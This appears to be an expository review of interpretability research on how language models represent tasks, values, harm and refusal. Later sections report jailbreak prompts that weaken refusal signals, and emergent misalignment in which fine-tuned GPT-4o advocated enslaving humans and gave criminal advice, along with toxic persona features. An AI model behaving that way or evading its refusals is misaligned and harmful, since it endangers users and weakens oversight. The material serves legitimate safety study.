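Language models seem to work differently. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts were lists of examples, each with a "Q:" line and an "A:" line. They copied activations from different tokens into the matching positions of prompts without examples. Activations from the colon after the final "A" made the models perform most of the 14 simple tasks. Activations from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A" had almost no effect on most tasks.

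Yet a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. It still did well when all the tasks shared a vocabulary, so it was not just recognizing words typical of each task. Information about the task persists throughout the prompt, but a representation that can make the model perform the task appears mainly just before an answer, then fades and returns before the next one.

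A transformer can work this way because its attention heads can go back to the examples whenever it produces an answer. The brain has no such record of the examples, so it has to hold the rule in some form. The lack of a sustained control signal therefore distinguishes a transformer from the brain as prefrontal theories describe it, but it doesn't mean that the model lacks rules.

Li and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for several different operations in a row, such as an antonym followed by something else. The vector from the colon usually produced only the first answer, and representations of the later operations formed at the commas between answers. If the model had represented the whole sequence as one higher-level rule, the colon vector should have contained more of the sequence. That vector differed slightly depending on whether the antonym task stood alone or began a sequence,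 so it contained some information about the wider task, but not enough to carry it out.

Some of these limits may come from the method. The researchers patched one token at one layer, and an activation from the colon after "Q" had some effect when they moved it to the answer position. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors to produce the right answers instead of extracting them from prompts. Their vectors worked at other positions, and in late layers where extracted ones fail. Models can therefore use a task vector in places where they don't normally form one, but they may never produce anything like these trained vectors by themselves.

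### What a single vector can hold

A task vector may also be too simple to represent certain rules. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it works like a single example, formed as a weighted blend of the examples in the prompt. They derived this from a simplified transformer in which learning a task means estimating a matrix *W* that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. With only one example to learn from, the estimate has the form

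*W* = *u* *v*ᵀ, so that *Wx* = (*v* · *x*) *u*

Every output is then a multiple of the same vector *u*. A rule that works in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter ("a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b"), requires both *y* = *Wx* and *x* = *Wy*. Both *x* and *y* must then be multiples of *u*, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice gives *x* = *c*²*x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. Of these two-way rules, the vector can therefore represent only "copy the input" and "reverse its sign".

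Llama-7B behaved much as the theory predicts. With ten examples in the prompt, it switched the case of letters perfectly, but with a task vector it was right only 55 percent of the time. It usually produced the right letter, but its choice of case was close to chance. When the task was only to capitalize letters, the task vector achieved 91 percent. Translating in both directions between English and Italian gave 70 percent with examples and 47 percent with the vector. The exceptions were copying, where the vector achieved 98 percent, and antonyms, where it achieved 73 percent compared with 83 percent with examples. Antonyms are a standard demonstration of task and function vectors, and are one of the few two-way relations to which this limit does not apply.

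Switching case has one more nested condition than capitalizing, because the correct operation depends on the letter's current case. The failure therefore suggests that a single extracted vector works less well after even a small increase in policy abstraction. The proof covers only simplified transformers, but the experiment shows a similar limit in a real one. The limit applies to the vector rather than the model, which handled the letters without difficulty when given the examples.

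Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, offer an explanation of what a fixed vector leaves out. For any attention head, they show that

output with examples = *w* · (output without examples) + *b*

where *w* is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt and *b* is what the head retrieves from the examples. Adding a fixed vector imitates *b* but ignores *w*, which scales the head's response to the current question. Xiong and colleagues estimated both quantities at every layer, averaged them over several prompts and applied them to new questions without examples. Across four models and eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, this worked better overall than fixed vectors. Only a small share of layers and positions mattered much for any one task, but they were different for different tasks. An engineer who had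 located one rule in a model would therefore have to search again for the next.

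## Abstract values and concrete decisions

The rules in the last two sections were about words, either repeating the first one or giving the opposite. *BACH-V* studies more abstract principles, in this case human values, and tests whether a model's representation of a value affects its decisions in particular cases. The study covered six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Integrity and equality are principles from which many rules follow, but satiety and rest are closer to needs.

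The researchers used three settings:

| Setting | What the model reads | Question | Did they remove clear-cut cases before steering? | Did steering shift the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | an explanation of what a value means | Is this text related to the value? | no | no |
| Event | a short story | Is this text related to the value? | yes | yes |
| Choice | a story that ends with two options | What would you do? | yes | yes |

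### Probes trained only on descriptions

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 sentences, half about the value and half unrelated to it. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly that word brought the value to mind. In one explanation of patriotism, the word "patriotism" scored 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3.

The researchers fitted a probe at every layer to the output *x* of the feed-forward block:

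*P*(*x*) = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

The fitting procedure looked for the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimize

average of (*y* − *P*(*x*))² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|

where *y* is GPT-4o's score for the word. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to zero. The probes trained on 90 percent of the explanations. The researchers then kept the layer where the predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores on the remaining 10 percent.

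Accuracy generally peaked in the middle layers, at layer 11 of 28 in the smaller Llama model, 14 of 32 in the larger one, 18 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. It peaked later in Qwen3-8B, at layer 25 of 36, and earlier in Gemma 2 9B, at layer 8 of 42. The researchers chose these layers from the descriptions alone, so the peaks don't show whether a model represents a value before it makes a decision.

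The probes' training data contained no events. Yet in all six models, the probes scored higher on average on events that involved the value they were trained on than on events that involved another value. This is good evidence that the representation carries over from definitions to stories, although the wording of some stories made the task easy. One printed example describes a scientist whose work was "sustained not by courage", and another mentions "a system at rest".

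The probing result for choices is weaker than it sounds. The researchers asked a model to analyze a story from the perspective of human values and probed the analysis, which is again a text about values. They did not probe the model while it was deciding between two options.

For steering, they used the probe's weights as the direction to add:

*x*′ = *x* + α*k* *w*, with *k* = *k*₀ / |*w*|

In all six models, raising the steering strength α made the models more likely to call an event related to the value and to choose the option that fitted it, and lowering α did the reverse. *BACH-V* shows these shifts only in graphs, without numerical effect sizes. The sizes would not be directly comparable anyway, because the researchers set the scale separately for each model, value and setting. For equality in Qwen3-8B, for example, the scaling factor was 0.04 for events and 0.02 for choices.

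### Why the descriptions did not move

Steering had no significant effect on judgments about descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors once encoded. They also mention a less interesting possibility, that descriptions lie in "safe regions" where steering makes little difference.

Steering changes the activation by construction, so what stayed the same was the model's answer. That answer had little room to change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in log-odds:

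log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c*

If *c* is 2, a probability of 50 percent rises to 88 percent, but one of 99.9 percent rises only to 99.99, and one of 0.1 percent only to 0.7. If half the descriptions start at 99.9 percent and half at 0.1, their average rises from 50 to 50.4 percent. If they all start at 50 percent, the average rises by 38 points.

For the descriptions in *BACH-V*, GPT-4o wrote half of the original sentences to be about the value and half to be unrelated to it, and the models judged most descriptions to be strongly related or strongly unrelated. The average judgment stayed near 50 percent however strongly the researchers steered the models. For events and choices, the researchers deleted the cases where the model was already nearly certain, and they had asked for event stories with an ambiguous relationship to the value. So the experiment compares certain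 answers with uncertain ones as much as it compares abstract texts with concrete ones. The anchor interpretation could still be right, but this result is no evidence for it. A fair test would use descriptions as ambiguous as the stories.

Other studies have steered answers to general questions where the answers did have room to change. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) derived directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, using about 200 short scenarios for each value. They then gave 14 models a five-point questionnaire about general moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and value, the score rose almost linearly with steering strength. They had searched all the layers for one that responded this way, so this result shows that such a layer nearly always exists, not that steering works throughout the network.

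*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) built steering directions by contrasting a model's replies to users that expressed a value with replies that did not. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with these directions raised the model's self-description scores in English by 1.9 to 2.4 points on a six-point scale, averaged over ten values. The same directions also increased how much the model expressed those values in its answers to concrete dilemmas. These questionnaires measure whether a model endorses a value rather than how it interprets one, so they don't repeat the test in *BACH-V*. Still, the results make it hard to argue that abstract values generally resist steering.

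Across the studies, a direction fitted to descriptions shifts judgments about events, and a direction fitted to concrete scenarios shifts agreement with general statements. The simplest explanation is that a model has one direction for each value and that both kinds of text activate it. That would show impressive generality but not a hierarchy, because the model would have no separate representation at the level of the act for the principle to control.

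A model's representation of a particular dilemma may include more than the general values involved, though. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted directions for six moral concerns and for 15 kinds of dilemma in which two of them conflict. In one dilemma, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The directions for the two conflicting concerns explained 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as a mismatched pair did, but less than half of it. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the rest to the conflict itself, but some of it may be noise, because each dilemma direction came from at most 20 scenarios in a space with 2,048 dimensions. The study also didn't use steering, so it can't show whether a model uses either kind of direction to decide.

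### A topic or a commitment

A direction might shift decisions merely by making a topic more prominent. The training labels in *BACH-V* make such directions more likely, because GPT-4o scored how much each word brought patriotism to mind, and an attack on patriotism would contain many of the same words.

Several of the printed examples fit this reading. In one, a book reviewer praises a mediocre novel to get early access to future releases. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answers that the text is unrelated to integrity. With steering, it answers that the text is related, because the review could compromise integrity. Steering toward courage likewise makes the model call the story about the scientist related to courage, on the grounds that the text contrasts courage with ego. A model only has to detect the subject of integrity or courage to give these answers, and needs no commitment to either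 value.

Choices are a better test. In one example, Llama 3 8B is asked to choose between keeping a promise to help a friend prepare for a job interview and staying for a meeting, at its manager's request, that could lead to a promotion. It chooses the meeting without steering and the promise when steered toward integrity, as a commitment to integrity should make it do. However, the researchers' template always put the option that expressed the value first, as option A, so a direction that favored "A" would have the same effect. The letters are also not fully reliable. When offered a free dessert, the same model once chose "A" (accept) but then wrote out the text of option B (decline).

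In a second set of choices, models read a request and a reply and judged whether the reply was reasonable. Steering was supposed to make "yes" more likely. Without steering, Mistral 7B answered "unknown" about a refusal to give technical details on how psychoactive drugs affect the brain. When the researchers steered it toward curiosity, it answered "yes". A commitment to curiosity should, if anything, make a model less likely to approve of that refusal, but a general push toward "yes" would produce this answer. One example can't establish that steering creates such a push. Swapping the order of the options and steering with directions for unrelated values would show how much of the overall effect the push explains.

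Probes can also pick up something even narrower than a topic. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for a direction that separates moral questions about rules from those about consequences. The probe classified every new question built from the training templates correctly. On 32 questions with fresh wording, it got 19 right, barely better than guessing, while matching against a simple list of keywords got 24 right. Yet steering along this direction changed the model's verdicts considerably, so a direction can strongly affect decisions even when it is unclear what it represents.

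*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes 91 features in Llama 3.2 1B that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts all ended in "morally", and the features were mostly detecting that word. Replacing it with "typically" reduced their average activation from 0.150 to 0.007, while adding "morally" to the neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

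### Knowing which value is at stake

A probe that detects the right value may still not detect what guides the decision. Behavioral studies give some reason to expect a gap between the two. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that six models' stated values poorly matched the actions they chose in scenarios from 12 cultures. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' responses to questionnaires and to everyday scenarios, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap persisted when models reasoned explicitly before acting. But stating a value is also behavior, so these studies don't show what a model represents.

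To study the models' internals, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". Other pairs involved etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. For each phrase, the researchers measured how much a model favored words such as "right" and "good" over words such as "wrong" and "bad". They then calculated how much higher this measure was for the better phrase in each pair than for the worse one.

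Activation patching on an earlier set of moral pairs had identified ten attention heads in each of 14 models, but these heads were not specific to morality. With "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about the other standards, a ratio of 1.00. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads reduced the model's preference by a fifth to a quarter, for moral and other standards alike. On 400 longer scenarios from ETHICS, a standard set of moral test questions, removing them reduced it by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads.

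The models could still distinguish the standards. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard human raters chose 81 to 92 percent of the time. So the researchers removed the direction for the moral standard, or swapped it for another standard's, in eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, the preference on moral pairs fell by only 2 to 11 percent. The direction's true contribution could be larger, because the researchers intervened at a single layer and later layers may have restored some of the information. But the evidence suggests that these models' moral preferences depend mostly on a general representation of good and bad, and a little on a representation of which standard applies.

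If the office assistant worked this way, it could correctly classify a request for a medical record as a privacy matter but refuse it mainly because it looked bad in general. Strengthening the assistant's representation of privacy might then have little effect on its refusals.

In some cases the represented information does not reliably affect the model's decisions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether a Gemma model distinguishes realized gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. A probe could read the distinction on new prompts, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took.

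In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied privacy using the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared appropriately for its context. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a consulting specialist but not with friends at a dinner party. Probes separated appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly in four models. Yet Llama 3.1 8B leaked private information in 42.5 percent of 200 scenarios in which it played a character whom a friend had trusted with a secret or who had a legitimate reason to share something.

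Wang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the norm but fails to act on it. However, their probes read activations from prompts that explicitly included the question of whether a practice was acceptable "from a privacy standpoint", while the role-play prompts included no such question. The model may not have represented the norm when it revealed the secret, in which case it failed to apply the norm to a new situation. Running the probe during the role-play would distinguish between these explanations.

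The researchers also separated three conditions that determine whether a disclosure is appropriate: the type of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent. These resemble the nested conditions for releasing a medical record. A classifier could identify each condition almost perfectly from its own small set of directions, but did no better than chance when using the sets for the other two.

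The conditions are therefore distinct by the first half of the separation test, but the researchers could not alter them one at a time with predictable results. On a benchmark of 270 confidential situations, Llama 3.1 8B leaked information in 24.1 percent of cases without steering. Steering toward privacy along a single condition raised that rate to 58.5 percent for information type, 62.6 percent for recipient and 53.3 percent for terms. Steering along all three reduced it to 2.6 percent. Even the combination was not dependable across models, since at double the strength it raised leaks in Llama 2 from 23.7 to 43.3 percent.

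## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusal is the best-studied behavioral rule in language models. Developers train for it deliberately, and researchers can easily count refusals. They can also use it to test fairly directly whether a broad judgment controls a particular act. For example, the office assistant might refuse to pass on a medical record because it represents the request as harmful, or it might refuse without any separate judgment about harm.

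### From one direction to several

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream largely determined whether a chat model refused. They calculated it as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests depended on this direction, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

The direction, which is the difference between the averages, could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because a chat model normally refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

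Refusal also turned out to occupy more than one dimension. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that control refusal instead of calculating them from averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. Every direction in a cone has the form

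*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the basic directions *b* are at right angles to one another. Any mixture of them also controls refusal, as long as none of the weights is negative.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions can be at right angles and still affect each other. Suppose *x* and *y* are two numbers in an activation, where *x* measures harm and *y* measures refusal, and the next layer replaces *y* with *y* + *x*. Raising *x* then raises *y* in the next layer, even though the two directions are at right angles. A cosine near zero between two directions therefore shows that the representations differ, but not whether one affects the other.

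A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. The safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or unclear requests. Yet steering along any of the 11 produced the same trade-off, in which more refusals of harmful requests came with more refusals of harmless ones. The researchers explain this by a shared core of refusal features, plus features specific to each category that affect the style of the refusal.

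Steering can also change the reason a model gives for refusing. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), one direction made models more likely to cite a lack of knowledge when refusing, and another made them more likely to cite safety. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Gemma 2 9B with 50 harmless questions. One group of features caused only eight refusals and another only seven, but the two sets of refusals differed in style. With one group, the model called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor", while with the other it replied that a language model can't personally learn or experience things.

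The reply about Spanish has two possible explanations. The steering may have caused the model to represent the question as dangerous and therefore refuse it. Or the steering may have triggered a refusal directly, and the model then generated a reason for refusing.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to tell harm and refusal apart by studying a model's mistakes. They used chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. For each model, they collected activations from harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it accepted. Then they took the mistakes, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which group these resembled. For an activation *h*, one version of the comparison is

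*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, refused harmful) − cos(*h*, accepted harmless)

The score is positive if the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

Activations grouped differently at two tokens near the end of the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, they grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled other harmful requests. The chat software then adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. At the last of these, activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same request now resembled the harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second.

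This evidence is correlational. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers the objection that activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm. The model would then accept some harmful requests because it had misjudged them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore steered models along two directions, a harmfulness direction taken from the last token of the request and a refusal direction taken from the last token of the prompt. Either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, instead of asking them to carry it out. For a user who wanted to make a cake, for example, the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, it answered "No". Steering toward harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal generally left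 it at "No".

This is good causal evidence that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that steering toward refusal leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but the evidence for this is less convincing. "No" is a refusing word, so a direction that made refusing words more likely would keep the answer at "No" even if the judgment changed. The problem appears in a case from their slides, where adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer about a plainly dangerous request from "Certainly" to "No". Steering toward refusal is unlikely to have made the model judge the request safe. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B", with their meanings swapped between trials, would have separated the judgment from the word.

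In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether a direction that produces the word "No" really mediates refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. They left open whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer. If they don't, even refusal is represented less abstractly here than it appears to be.

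Still, a model's refusal signal can change without much change in its harmfulness signal. Some prompts that get past a model's refusals weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. Training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a safeguard called Latent Guard, which classifies requests by that signal instead of relying on the model to refuse. On persuasively worded harmful prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

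### What refusal depends on in four models

*HARC* (2026) reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families and proposes training that ties them together. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Zhao and colleagues had found about 0.1 in Llama 2.

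These low cosines compare directions from different positions in the text. At the last token of the request in GPT-OSS, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.977 after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson gives this figure little weight because the requests used to calculate the two directions overlapped. In the model's reasoning before its answer, the cosine was 0.49. So a harm signal at one token is nearly orthogonal to a refusal signal at a later one, but harm and refusal are not nearly orthogonal everywhere in the model.

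Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the experiment with the question about harm. Steering toward harm reversed 33 percent of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a rerun that compared the harm direction with a random direction of equal strength. The causal evidence that this direction represents harm is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

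The study mainly aimed to find out whether refusal depends only on harm or on a model's wider moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson represented that knowledge with directions that separate moral from neutral text in three collections (short stories, fables and everyday situations). In OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, these directions formed early. After 1,000 training steps, their cosine with the fully trained version was already 0.869. The refusal direction appeared mostly in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its cosine with its closest precursor in the earlier model was only 0.155.

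Reblitz-Richardson then used activation patching on 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. A pair might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and for help managing it honestly. Copying activations between the two requests changed two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. The next step was to copy only the part of the activation that lay along *k* moral directions:

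*R*(*k*) = effect of copying *k* moral directions / effect of copying everything

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The model's judgment used more moral content as the number of directions rose, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at about a quarter of the full effect. Copying only the harm direction produced a similar share, 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a perception of harm and uses little of the model's other moral knowledge.

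That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, most of what drives refusal is still unidentified. The test of the difference between judgment and refusal was also inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.21 and a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39. In addition, the experiment measured an internal refusal signal rather than actual refusals. OLMo is a poor model for measuring refusals because it refused only about 17 percent of requests even when their intent was most clearly harmful.

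The other three models did not all follow the same pattern:

| Model | What refusal depends on | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | mainly harm, as far as is known | causal, from patching 42 pairs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | broad moral content | patching at one chosen layer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | more than harm, but unclear how much more | patching 19 pairs, inconclusive |
| GPT-OSS-20B | harm | correlational, from comparing directions |

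In Llama, the moral directions carried 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone carried 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a check on the OLMo result rather than a second full causal test, partly because the choice of layer was open. But it is still an intervention, and its result goes against the OLMo result. Disabling the refusal direction in Llama lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, while disabling random directions had almost no effect. In OLMo, disabling the refusal direction changed accuracy by only two percentage points.

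In one behavioral intervention on GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson began the model's written reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, and the model refused all seven requests tested. The judgment about harm influenced the refusals, but it was written in the text and may not have acted through the harm direction.

### From a specific danger to a refusal

None of these experiments shows how a model gets from the words of a request to a judgment of harm. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced its feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute whose 30 million features are easier to interpret than the original neurons. They could then graph how the features raised or lowered one another's activation on a particular prompt.

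In one graph, a user asks how to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The request features, together with features that respond to any dialogue between a user and an assistant, activate a more general group for harmful requests and refusals. That group raises the probability of "I", the word that very often begins the model's refusals.

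If the user had asked for a history of bombs, the weapon features would presumably still have been active, but the features for making a bomb should have been weaker. The harm judgment depends on both the topic and what the user wants done with it, so it already involves nested conditions.

The graph for this prompt puts harmful requests and refusals in a single group. To separate them, Lindsey and colleagues averaged the connections between features across many prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden access to a computer system, fed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, which in turn fed into refusal features deeper in the model. The features for particular dangers were active mostly in ordinary text, while the general ones were active mostly in conversations with an assistant. When the researchers trained their substitute on ordinary text alone, it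 contained very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about many separate dangers in its initial training, and that later training connects these to a general "harmful request" feature that triggers refusal. This fits the late appearance of the refusal direction in OLMo.

The graphs describe the substitute rather than the model itself, so Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses. They tested some by changing features in the real model, including those involved in refusing to write an advertisement for a dangerous combination of cleaning products. The results led them to suspect that the "refusal direction" of earlier studies really represents harm in general, but Zhao and colleagues had instead concluded that it mainly produces refusal words. The two groups studied different models, and Lindsey and colleagues note that stronger safety training might explain why they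 had to intervene at an earlier step. The GPT-OSS results suggest another reason for the disagreement, since how closely a refusal direction resembles harm can depend on the token where researchers measure it.

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. But other evidence supports the first link in the chain. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) studied harmless requests that Gemma 2 2B accepted but came close to refusing. For a request about how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, they identified an "infectious disease" feature that triggers refusal. So a topic feature can cause a refusal even when the request is harmless.

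The general harm feature also doesn't seem to replace the specific ones. According to *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, different kinds of harm have different directions within a shared space. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

### A principle or a trigger?

A principle should lead to many different rules and acts. In the refusal circuit, many specific dangers instead converge on a general judgment of harm, which leads mostly to one kind of act. "Harmful" therefore looks more like the condition in the rule "refuse harmful requests" than a principle above that rule. The harm signal represents the condition, and the refusal signal represents the act. The rule itself may have no separate representation, only the connections between the two signals. That would explain how training can change whether a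 model refuses while leaving its harm signal nearly intact.

Models seem to separate the condition (judging a request harmful) from the act (refusing it) fairly well. Researchers can detect each at its own position, and steering them has different effects. When models make mistakes, they sometimes judge a request harmful but comply, and sometimes judge it harmless but refuse. Llama is an exception, because disabling refusal there also damaged moral judgment. However, none of these studies separates a principle from a rule, which is a different distinction.

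The chain in Claude has more than two steps, so it is better evidence of ordering than most studies of attention heads. Its steps become more general, from a weapon to harmful requests of all kinds, and then specific again when the model chooses a word, rather than running from principle to rule to act. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention heads.

The steering experiments show that harm influences refusal. It is harder to establish that refusal has much less influence on the judgment of harm. The harm signal is strongest at an earlier token than the refusal signal, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so some of the asymmetry again comes from the architecture. The question about the cake could have avoided this problem, because the model gave its judgment after the steering, but "No" was a poor choice of answer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*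 (Zhong and Li, 2026) found in two models that a representation of the model's persona can also govern whether a refusal is expressed.

The case for a principle would be stronger if the same judgment of harm shaped acts other than refusing. Early evidence comes from preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which describes a "refuse and redirect" feature that responds to harm and shifts which answer a model picks in multiple-choice questions. An experiment could strengthen the office assistant's harm signal while it sends a medical record, summarizes it for a manager or stores it in a shared folder. A trigger for refusal would make the assistant decline all three tasks. A principle should also lead it to ask for consent, leave out the diagnosis or choose a private folder, depending on the task.

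## Narrow training that changes broad behavior

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterward, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If the network had stored the lesson as a separate narrow rule, the training should have affected only its code.

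How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Whether the training causes broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer's intentions.

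This control may not work in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, the direction of the first training step. That step favored misaligned answers more strongly with the insecure code in 69 percent of groups of related prompts, though only by a small amount.

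A fault can spread from code to unrelated questions only if the network uses the same general representation for both and training on particular acts can change that representation. It could represent a principle such as "avoid harming people", but it could also represent a character, a writing style or a broad distinction between good and bad.

Here the influence runs upward, because training on specific acts changes something more general. This doesn't contradict top-down control, because that concerns how a network behaves while it runs, and training changes the network itself. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to edit only one rule, since an office assistant fine-tuned to release medical records might also start recommending fraud.

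### Features that resemble characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the general representation inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other fields, from health to car maintenance. All the faulty datasets caused broad misalignment, while the correct versions did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

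Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader gave wrong ones higher scores. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes said it had a "bad boy" persona.

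To find such representations, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features, drawn from a set of 2.1 million. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on questions likely to elicit misalignment. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

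The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding any of the ten to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models suppressed it. The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers in tests.

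Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned many characters from ordinary text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice helps the model predict bad training answers, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

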